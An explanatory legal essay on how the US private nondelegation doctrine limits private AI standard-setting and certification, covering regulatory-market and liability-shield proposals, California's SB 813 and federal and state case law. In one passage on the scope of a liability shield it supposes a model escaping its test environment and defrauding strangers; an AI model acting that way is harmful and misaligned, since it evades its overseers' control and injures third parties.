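# The private nondelegation doctrine and private AI governance in the United States

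## What is private AI governance, and why does it raise a constitutional question?

In private AI governance, private bodies, usually with authority from government, set standards for artificial intelligence systems or check whether developers meet them. These bodies may be nonprofits, testing companies or associations of the developers themselves. In the United States the idea moved from scholarship into law in 2026. In June, Connecticut's governor signed a bill that, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), creates a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that judge AI systems against goals set by the state. California enacted its own law on such organizations in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license competing private verifiers nationally. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns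 for such laws, welcomed the plan.

All of these measures give private bodies some part in a public task. American constitutional law limits that part through the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars government from giving a private body public power without supervising its use. Whether an AI law conflicts with the doctrine depends a good deal on the details of its design.

"Private governance" is also used more loosely. In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Kevin Frazier uses it to mean the policies that technology companies write for their own products. The companies receive no government power when they write these policies, so there is no question of delegation (a government's transfer of one of its powers to another body).

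### Why hand the work to private bodies?

Advocates' first argument is about expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describe a "technical deficit" in existing AI rules. Legislators can require a system to be fair or robust, but nobody has settled what measured performance would meet those requirements. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with Canada's toy rules, under which a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. The main international standard for managing AI directs a business to adopt objectives such as fairness, but it has no comparably specific tests and leaves the business to work out what the objectives mean technically.

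The government could instead pay its own scientists to invent the tests, most obviously at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. A June 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for a private market because the science has to be built quickly and then rebuilt as models improve, and paying customers would attract the necessary people and capital. Some evidence points the other way. Hadfield and Clark themselves report that China's state-authorized standards body soon produced numerical tests for chatbots, including a rule that a model refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. They add that nobody yet knows how those tests affect the quality and cost of the systems.

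Some advocates of private governance argue that the government cannot match what industry pays AI experts. In December 2025 NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, advertised a CAISI job evaluating AI models at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Not every advocate relies on this argument. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, grants that the American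 and British AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired well, and he does not list recruitment among the problems specific to government.

Private governance can also move faster than federal regulation. A federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take public comments before the rule can bind anyone, whereas a company, as Frazier points out, can rewrite its policies when it likes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that a framework calibrated for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, its successor. Ball adds that a lack of money also slows the government. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, yet it runs on outdated computer systems and lacks the funds to do its job.

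A public agency might still be able to do this work. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency market salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But he claims that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly done so for self-regulatory organizations (SROs). These are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under a public agency, as FINRA does for stockbrokers. His argument therefore depends on what Congress has done so far, and Congress could act differently in the future.

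### Two designs

Hadfield and Clark, who first circulated their proposal in 2019, also object that when government leaves AI standards to industry committees, private engineers end up deciding political matters, such as how much discrimination to tolerate in return for efficiency. They call this a "democratic deficit." Under their remedy, regulatory markets, government sets the required outcomes, which may be numbers (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or principles (public confidence in road safety). It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. Firms must buy regulatory services from a licensee, but they can choose which one and can switch. The chosen regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the firm, and can collect fines if the government authorizes it. Officials audit the results and can suspend or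 revoke a license. Because every licensee must achieve the same outcomes, the regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

Their worked example concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date by which developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find out what harmful help it will give. An expert group decides which companies get licenses. At first it applies a general principle, roughly that a company's tests must warrant high confidence that a model would not help non-state attackers produce certain toxins, even when attacked with the best methods known. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence," and they add specific metrics over time.

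Ball took much of his inspiration from an earlier version of that paper, but he made participation voluntary and changed the incentive. At the time he was a fellow at Fathom. His framework works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. Applicants need technical and legal credibility and must show independence from industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part seeks certification from one of these bodies, which checks the developer against its own published safety and security standards and audits it once a year.
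3. Certification brings a liability shield. If someone misuses the model and injures a third party, the victim cannot sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injury.
4. The shield does not cover a developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it for non-compliance.
5. The commission periodically audits and relicenses the private bodies. If it revokes a negligent body's license, every developer under that body loses the shield.

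Ball's versions of the shield differ in scope. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, it covers all tort liability in the state. The paper limits it to misuse by others, so a developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test environment and defrauded strangers, and civil rights and consumer protection claims would survive. Ball also describes a milder option, a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. He justifies protecting developers by analogy with older infrastructure, noting that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. California's SB 813 began with a similar design. Its 2025 version gave civil immunity for harms from AI models certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

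### Who watches the private regulator?

The main policy objection is that private regulators will go easy on the companies whose business they need. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025), Anton Leicht compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark also cite those agencies as a warning, as well as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The crashes followed years of weak federal oversight of an arrangement that let Boeing certify much of its own work.

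They reply that both failures came from government neglect. The rating agencies were immune from liability for their errors and had no formal public oversight, and the aviation regulator was severely underfunded. They think a licensing authority that audits results and actually revokes licenses would keep private regulators honest. It would also have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies, and those regulators would have reason to report a rival that cheated. Ball relies on the threat that a body's members would lose the shield together, which he admits is a blunt instrument. A developer that joins a lax body risks losing its protection through another member's disaster, so it should prefer a strict one. He also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping recent industry employees off the boards.

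These replies are weakest where there are few companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market for regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three firms build a given kind of AI, and a regulator with so few clients would depend heavily on keeping each one. Thomas expects a frontier industry body to have perhaps a dozen members. He makes a related point against Ball's scheme, which also allows small bodies for niche products. Collective punishment works through peer pressure, he argues, and there is little of that in a body with few members.

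Timing is a separate difficulty. Leicht argues that a developer loses its liability shield only after the harm has happened, and that developers who expect their next model to transform the world may not worry much about a lawsuit. This objection is stronger against Ball's voluntary scheme than against a compulsory one.

Government may also need the expertise that private governance was meant to supply. Thomas argues that officials who want to know whether a private tester's results are valid will have to build and run their own tests. Hadfield and Clark agree that government would still need in-house specialists, though they hope it would need fewer. Without them, its supervision of private regulators may be mostly nominal, which is a constitutional problem as well as a practical one.

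### From advice to public power

A regulator does several jobs, and a law can give a private body some of them without the others. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes a range from voluntary codes to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions. The two designs above fall at different points in that range.

| Function | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Government sets outcomes; the private regulator writes technical requirements | The private body writes and publishes the standards |
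| Testing | Private regulator | Private body |
| Certifying | No separate certificate; the firm must hold a contract with a licensed regulator | Private body certifies developers that opt in |
| Conferring a legal benefit | None; the duty to buy services replaces the incentive | Certification brings the liability shield |
| Investigating | Private regulator monitors firms; government audits the regulator | Private body audits yearly; the commission can investigate bodies and developers |
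| Punishing or blocking | Private regulator can fine firms with government authorization | Private body can withdraw the shield, but has no stated power to fine or to stop a release |

Private testing of AI models usually raises no constitutional problem on its own. Suppose a private laboratory checks whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and publishes the result. Anyone, including the developer, can ignore the report. Now suppose a state lets a developer that passed use the result as evidence in court, which is roughly the benefit that Fathom attributes to Connecticut's program. The laboratory's opinion then carries some weight, but a judge or jury still decides the case. If a pass instead blocks the lawsuit, the laboratory has in practice decided whether an injured stranger can recover anything from the developer, and the stranger never agreed to the arrangement.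 If a statute forbids anyone to release a model that has not passed, the laboratory can keep a product off the market. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that such a decision could put billions of dollars and years of research at stake, and that Congress generally cannot give private parties this kind of coercive power without government supervision.

The laboratory ran the same test each time. Only the legal consequences changed.

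### The private nondelegation doctrine

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the federal government may use help from a private body if a federal agency has authority over that body and supervises its work. The private body may advise as long as federal officials keep the power to decide, a limit the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2025.

Unlike the private nondelegation doctrine, the public nondelegation doctrine applies when Congress delegates power to a government agency. It requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have applied this requirement loosely, upholding a law that told an official to set "fair and equitable" prices. If Congress told the Commerce Department to set testing rules that prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI, the dispute would be over whether that instruction was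 definite enough. But if Congress gave the same instruction to a private association and let its rules bind developers without any agency's approval, the lack of supervision would be a defect however precise the instruction was.

The private nondelegation doctrine has two sources. The first is the separation of powers. The Constitution assigns federal powers to particular branches of government, and a branch may not give its powers to outsiders. The second is due process, the guarantee of fair treatment before government takes life, liberty or property. A law can violate due process by letting some businesses make binding rules for their competitors.

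Due process covers only part of what worries the policy critics, who mostly fear that a private regulator will be too lenient with its clients. The due process concern is that a regulator may have reason to be harsh. For instance, a standards body run by the largest AI developers could write rules that a smaller rival cannot meet. A law could guard well against one of these problems and do little about the other.

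Scholars also disagree about whether the doctrine is a single rule. *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law* explores a further basis for it in Article II of the Constitution, which concerns executive power. That basis would matter most for private bodies that enforce rules. Alexander Volokh, in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, doubts that any general ban on private delegation exists. He finds several doctrines under the one name, some about whether Congress can give a power away and others about whether the recipient can exercise it. On that view, an AI certifier that a court approves under one doctrine could still fail under another.

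## What have federal courts allowed private bodies to do?

Federal courts have let private bodies advise agencies, draft rules for them, make their calculations and collect their fees. The courts disagree about how far a private body may go in enforcing the law. They usually ask whether a public agency has authority over the private body and makes the decision. This subordination test comes from Supreme Court cases of the 1930s and 1940.

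### Competitors as lawmakers

*Schechter Poultry* (1935) concerned a New Deal law under which trade groups could propose codes of fair competition and the President could give them legal force. The government argued that the groups' involvement made up for the lack of limits on the President. The Supreme Court replied that turning private groups into legislatures would be "utterly inconsistent" with the Constitution. But the law failed because Congress had given the President too little guidance, which is a public nondelegation problem, and not because of the private groups' role. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), a horseracing case, that the groups were only advisers because the President had complete discretion over their proposals.

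The law in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let the coal industry set labor rules without an official's approval. Companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. The agreement bound every other company in the scheme, and a company that stayed out paid a heavy tax. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule makers were competitors of the companies that had to obey, rather than disinterested officials.

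Congress rewrote the law the next year. Coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify their proposals. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), reasoning that the industry was no longer making the law. The producers had the same interests as before, but a public body could now overrule them.

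### How much must the agency do?

The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contribution rate each quarter. A private nonprofit administers the fund and supplies the financial projections used to set the rate. The challengers argued that the nonprofit was in effect setting a tax.

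The Court disagreed. Duncan (2026) identifies four reasons in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Fifth Circuit's latest opinion on horseracing. The FCC appointed the nonprofit's board and approved its budget. The nonprofit made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic." It had to follow the FCC's directives, and the FCC could review its actions afresh.

The challengers also complained that the FCC approved the projections without scrutiny. The Court did not ask for evidence that the agency often disagreed with its adviser. It was enough that a projection had no legal effect until the FCC approved it, even if the FCC gave its approval readily. On that reasoning, an agency with few AI experts could perhaps satisfy the test by adopting whatever standards its private adviser proposed, although the policy concern about nominal supervision would remain.

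Setting AI standards requires judgments, such as how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. *Consumers' Research* does not establish that an adviser on such questions may have as much influence as one that adds up telephone revenues. A Fifth Circuit case about health insurance comes closer to establishing that.

### Texas v. Rettig and private certification

Many states pay private insurers a fixed amount per patient to run Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Federal law requires these payments to be "actuarially sound." The Department of Health and Human Services therefore required an actuary to certify them under the standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private professional body. After Congress imposed a new fee on health insurers, the Board told actuaries to count such charges when calculating sound payments. This in effect made the states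 cover the insurers' fee, and several sued.

In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the states, treating the certificate as a reasonable condition on federal approval. The department had reviewed and accepted the Board's standards, and it still made the final decision on each state's contract with its insurers.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, issued a statement objecting that a private group had made what was essentially a legislative decision that cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. The statement has no legal force, and the same three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, but it shows that some justices would closely scrutinize a private technical standard that imposed large costs.

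*Rettig* is the closest federal precedent for private certification of AI. If an agency approved AI models and required a private laboratory's certificate as one condition of approval, it could rely directly on *Rettig*. The case would provide less support for a law under which the certificate itself gave the developer a legal benefit, without a later decision by an official.

### The horseracing cases

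Most of the recent law comes from cases about thoroughbred racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee the Authority.

At first the FTC could reject a proposed rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute or with rules already approved. When people objected to the Authority's limits on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC had so little control over the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted the amended rulemaking system.

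The plaintiffs objected that a rule the FTC disliked might still bind the industry for a time, because the FTC must approve a consistent rule within 60 days of publishing it but must follow a longer procedure to change one. Judges on both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits answered that the FTC could postpone the date new rules take effect.

The courts have split over enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for injunctions (court orders to stop doing something). The law requires it to hire another organization to enforce the doping rules, and it hired a private one. A person who loses can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty stays in force during the appeal unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. By June 2026 the Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

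Duncan describes one case in which a veterinarian forgot to clear two buckets of a newly banned substance out of a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began. The Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and barred the veterinarian from practice for 14 months, although nobody claimed that the substance had been used on a horse after the ban. The administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

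The Fifth Circuit considered review at that stage too late. Although the FTC can cancel a fine, it cannot undo a search, and it may never review the case if the accused person settles. Duncan compares the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the mayor hearing appeals. Even with those appeals, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit. On this view, the Authority's power to seek injunctions is even worse, because the FTC has no role in those lawsuits at any stage.

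The Sixth Circuit first noted that the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in all its applications, so a few lawful applications would defeat it. The judges imagined a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much. Such a case would need no search or subpoena, and the FTC could consider the penalty afresh before it became final. The Authority had never sought an injunction. People it searched or fined could still bring narrower challenges.

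The two courts also disagree about whether the FTC could use its rulemaking power to restrain an overzealous Authority. The Sixth Circuit thought it could. Duncan replies that an agency cannot rewrite a division of labor that Congress put in the statute. Another part of the same law supports this reading, because it suggests that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge. If a seller hides certain drug treatments from a horse's buyer, the Authority can only recommend that the FTC take action.

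The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about investigations and lawsuits, because later review of a penalty does little or nothing about either. The Sixth Circuit's example of the filmed jockey is a fair objection to striking down every enforcement provision at once, but it is weakened by the fact that a penalty that takes effect immediately can keep the jockey from riding long before the FTC rules.

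### The comparison with FINRA

Congress modeled the racing law on the law that governs FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization, and its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Courts have repeatedly upheld FINRA's role. Duncan finds that the resemblance ends when it comes to enforcement:

| Power | SEC and FINRA | FTC and the racing Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the private body's rules | SEC can | FTC can |
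| Reviewing penalties | SEC can | FTC can |
| Investigating violations and enforcing the rules itself | SEC can | FTC cannot |
| Suing violators in court | Only the SEC | Only the Authority |
| Removing the private body's directors | SEC can, for cause | Only the Authority's own board can |
| Ending the private body's regulatory role | SEC can | FTC cannot |

The older FINRA cases may also be less secure than they look. Duncan notes that they dealt mainly with rulemaking and none considered a challenge to private executive power. The Fifth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

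The D.C. Circuit took up part of that question in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of violating an earlier order, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and a firm outside FINRA generally cannot deal with the investing public. The court found that Alpine would probably win on its private nondelegation claim. It let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting review had run out.

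*Alpine* was a preliminary ruling about a single sanction, but it bears on AI certifiers. If a developer needs a certificate to stay in business, a private body could do similar damage by withdrawing it. Under *Alpine*'s reasoning, a right to appeal after the withdrawal may not be enough.

### Where the horseracing dispute stands

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts in June 2025 to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck down the enforcement provisions in June 2026. The Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, had not issued its new decision by July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

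The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, so the law has stayed in force there except in Louisiana, which a separate order exempts. In October 2024, the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling on hold, with only Justice Jackson dissenting. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* notes that the racing rules did not govern any races in the Fifth Circuit's three states at the time.

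Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026) lists August 28 as the extended deadline for the other side's response. The petition was still pending on September 8.

### When is a body private?

The private nondelegation doctrine applies only to private bodies, and a statute's label does not settle whether a body is private. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad at issue in the case, met all three conditions even though Congress had called it private.

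Duncan finds that the racing Authority meets none of them. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the racing law, and it chooses its own board. One plaintiff warned that Congress could then give all executive power to private corporations and escape the constitutional rules for appointing federal officers. Duncan answers that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the appointment rules should apply to the directors of such corporations.

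A governmental body can still face constitutional problems, as in the Amtrak litigation. Congress had let Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards, which affected the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that a private company could not share regulatory power equally with an agency. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2015 because Amtrak was not private. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down the arrangement on due process grounds because Amtrak had a financial interest in regulating its competitors.

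### Is there a private nondelegation doctrine at all?

The Amtrak litigation fits Volokh's view that courts have combined several different rules under one name. Volokh argues that Congress must supply an intelligible principle whoever receives the power, but that any further limit must come from another part of the Constitution, such as the due process guarantee, rather than from a general ban on private delegation.

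Volokh reads *Carter Coal* as a due process case. The opinion supports this reading, since the Court said that the coal law denied rights protected by the Fifth Amendment and emphasized the producers' conflicting interests. If Volokh is right, the decision has little bearing on a private body with no stake in the industry, such as a nonprofit AI laboratory that took no money from developers.

Other Supreme Court decisions also help his argument, though not equally:

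- In *Butte City Water Co. v. Baker* (1905), the Court reasoned that if Congress could let local miners make rules about mining claims, it could give the same power to a state legislature. The power actually in dispute was the state's.
- *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908) upheld a safety law that let the American Railway Association choose the standard height of the couplings on freight cars. A federal commission then had to announce the Association's choice.
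- *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) upheld compulsory tobacco inspection that could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed.
- *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939) upheld federal orders on milk prices that depended on the approval of milk producers.

The railway case is the most useful to Volokh and the most relevant to AI. A trade association set a binding technical standard, and the commission had no evident power to refuse it. This is hard to reconcile with a strict subordination test, although the Court said little about the point and the association's choice was narrow. The tobacco and milk cases are easier to reconcile with the test because officials wrote those rules and the private parties could only decide whether the rules would take effect.

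Lower courts nevertheless treat the doctrine as real, and the Fifth and D.C. Circuits have both relied on it to rule against private bodies. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court restated the subordination test but found the FCC's administrator subordinate, so it did not have to decide what happens when a private body is not. The Sixth Circuit left open whether subordination is always enough, since both sides in its case had assumed that it was. Volokh may yet persuade the Supreme Court, but a legislature drafting an AI law today would be unwise to count on it.

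His distinction mattered in the horseracing litigation. The racing Authority's conflict-of-interest rules bar people with financial interests in the horses it regulates from serving on its board. In the Fifth Circuit, those rules were enough to defeat the due process claim against the law as written, and the plaintiffs produced no evidence of self-dealing at trial. But the rules did not save the Authority's enforcement powers, because even a neutral investigator can lack supervision.

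### Rulemaking and enforcement

The appeals courts largely agree about rulemaking. A private body may write the first draft of a rule, including its contested policy choices, if an agency can change the rule for its own policy reasons. The agency does not also have to run the body. Texas objected that the FTC, unlike the FCC in *Consumers' Research*, neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, but Duncan thought the FTC's final say over the rules mattered far more. The Fifth Circuit held that an agency needs more than the power to check proposals for consistency, and the D.C. Circuit held that it needs more than an equal share in the decision.

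Enforcement is less settled because the courts disagree about when the agency must be involved. The Sixth Circuit accepts later review by the agency, at least against a facial challenge. The D.C. Circuit wanted review before an expulsion took effect. The Fifth Circuit objects to private investigations and lawsuits that begin without the agency's approval, but it has accepted private enforcement when officials can take control, as under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue someone for defrauding the federal government. The government may take over the suit, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed. Duncan points out that the FTC has none of those powers over the racing Authority.

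All these courts would therefore probably allow a private body to draft AI tests for a federal agency to adopt or rewrite. If the same body could search a developer's offices and suspend a model by its own decision, with an appeal to the agency afterwards, the law granting those powers might survive a facial challenge in the Sixth Circuit and fail one in the Fifth.

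## Can a state hand AI standards or certification to private bodies?

A state has more freedom than Congress to hand AI standards or certification to private bodies, because the federal separation of powers, the source of much of the private nondelegation doctrine, does not control how a state organizes its own government. But the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee binds every state, and each state's constitution adds limits that vary widely.

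The usual authority on state delegations is *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937). A dairy complained that Virginia had given lawmaking power to a commission that fixed milk prices. The Supreme Court answered that the division of power among a state's organs is "commonly, if not always, a question for the state itself." The milk commission was a public body, so the ruling does not strictly cover private ones. Volokh argues on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the Article I nondelegation doctrine does not apply to state delegations at all.

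If *Carter Coal* is a due process decision, as Volokh believes, its reasoning against letting businesses regulate their competitors applies to state laws too.

### Neighbors with a veto

The main due process cases concern land. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), a city ordinance let the owners of two-thirds of the property along a street require the city to impose a building line on everyone there. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because it set no standard for the owners, who could act from self-interest or on a whim.

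In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), Seattle allowed a home for poor elderly people in a residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The Court objected that the neighbors had no official duty and were free to refuse for selfish reasons.

Between those decisions, in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), the Court upheld an ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners agreed. It reasoned that the owners had the power only to lift a ban that the city had validly imposed. Imposing a restriction is hard to distinguish from declining to lift one, and *Roberge* seems to fit both descriptions. The Court explained the different outcomes by saying that billboards could do harm that justified a ban, whereas nobody had shown that the old people's home would.

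A state law that forbade releasing any AI model without a private laboratory's approval would invite comparison with *Roberge*. The state could reply that its laboratory, unlike the neighbors in *Roberge*, had to apply published tests and answer to a public official.

### What state constitutions add

*Nondelegation in the States* (Silver, 2022) explains that state courts apply nondelegation rules to much more than a legislature's grants of power to agencies. State courts also need not copy federal law. The California Supreme Court, for example, upheld the makeup of the state's Coastal Commission under the state constitution even though the challengers relied heavily on federal separation-of-powers cases.

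In California, a delegation is invalid if the legislature fails to decide the fundamental policy, to give adequate standards, or to provide safeguards against arbitrary rules and favoritism. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine?* describes this test and calls the doctrine "moribund" because courts often apply it with little rigor.

The leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (Tobriner, 1968), concerned a proposed ordinance in the city of Alhambra that would have kept firefighters' salaries at or above the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that this was not an unlawful delegation. Alhambra's voters would be making the policy choice themselves, and Los Angeles had good reason not to set salaries too high because it had to pay them to its own firefighters.

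*Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971) shows that a law can still fail under the California doctrine. The state had let timber owners and operators write logging rules, which a public board could only approve or reject. A state appeals court struck down the arrangement because the rule makers had a financial interest in weak rules and the legislature had given them little guidance.

But a California law can survive with limited public review. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a law for farms and unions that cannot agree on a first contract. A private mediator proposes the terms, and a state board can put them into force. The board can reject terms only on narrow grounds, such as a clear factual error. In *Hess Collection Winery v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board*, an appeals judge had objected in a separate opinion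 that the same law gave the power to "a private person, not a publicly accountable official." The supreme court upheld the law because the legislature had made the basic policy choice, listed factors for the mediator to consider, and provided for review by the board and the courts. The mediator was also neutral, unlike the timber owners.

Texas is stricter. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), its supreme court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a program to destroy an insect pest. The court set out eight questions for private delegations:

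1. Can a public body meaningfully review what the private one does?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply them to individuals?
4. Does it have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with its public job?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
6. Is its power narrow in time, extent and subject?
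7. Does it have special qualifications for the work?
8. Has the legislature given it sufficient standards?

An AI certifier's expertise would help it on the seventh question, but it would do badly on the fourth, on conflicts of interest, if developers paid its fees. Texas courts weigh conflicts of interest together with public review, so a certifier that passes the federal subordination test could still fail in Texas.

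Antitrust law is another constraint. Volokh's *New Private-Regulation Skepticism* lists it, along with due process and nondelegation, among the main grounds on which courts have ruled against private regulators. One of the article's examples is North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled and which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that such a board is exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state may therefore want to supervise an AI standards body run by developers even where the federal nondelegation doctrine does not require it.

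### Adopting a private standard

A state can also leave certification to officials but use a private body's standard, which is called incorporation by reference. Static incorporation adopts one edition of the standard. If a law requires developers to follow the 2026 edition of a testing standard, the legislature can read that edition before it votes, and later editions have no legal force until the state adopts them. Dynamic incorporation adopts whatever edition is current, so the private body can change what the law requires by revising its standard.

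State courts have generally been more suspicious of laws that adopt a private standard along with its future revisions (dynamic incorporation) than of laws that adopt a fixed version (static incorporation). But a fixed AI test may be obsolete within months. *Texas v. Rettig*, the Medicaid case, shows that a private board's later revision can be expensive. According to Emory Law, Judge Ho of the Fifth Circuit objected that the Constitution does not permit the delegation of legislative power, "especially not to private parties."

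*Kugler* supports dynamic incorporation in California, because Alhambra's pay floor would have moved whenever Los Angeles changed its salaries. But its reasoning depended on Los Angeles having its own reasons to be careful. That reasoning might apply to an international standards body that writes for the whole world, but it would apply less well to a group of AI developers that knew the next edition of its standard would bind or excuse its own members.

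### SB 813, from shield to evidence

California's SB 813 changed so much between March 2025 and September 2026 that an argument against one version may not apply to another.

| Version | Who sets standards | Who assesses AI | Who supervises the assessor | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MRO, in a plan the attorney general accepts | MRO | Attorney general | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
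| May 2025 | MRO, subject to the attorney general's minimum requirements for plans | MRO | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | IVO, in a plan a state commission accepts | IVO | State commission | None listed |
| June 2026 | State commission | AI auditors, with IVOs for the higher standard | State commission and its parent agency | None listed |
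| Enacted, September 2026 | State agency identifies standards; IVO proposes its own methods | IVO, if a developer hires one | Government Operations Agency | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

In the bill's first version, the private certifiers were multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The attorney general had to designate at least one, after deciding whether its plan would ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk." The bill did not define that phrase, and it barred the attorney general from modifying a plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that each MRO would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organizations, including itself, to qualify.

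A coalition of consumer, technology and children's groups made the delegation argument most directly. It wrote to the committee that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority" and gave the attorney general too little direction for judging the plans. That argument is close to California's own legal test, although the coalition cited no constitutional doctrine in the passage.

Other 2025 writing on AI and the Constitution addressed different limits. Frazier, in The Regulatory Review, wrote about states regulating conduct beyond their borders. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examined due process and free speech objections to model licensing, under which government itself would decide whether a developer could release a model.

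The bill's author soon agreed to weaken the shield. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version protected only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. The attorney general would also set minimum requirements for plans and write conflict-of-interest rules, but still could not modify an individual plan.

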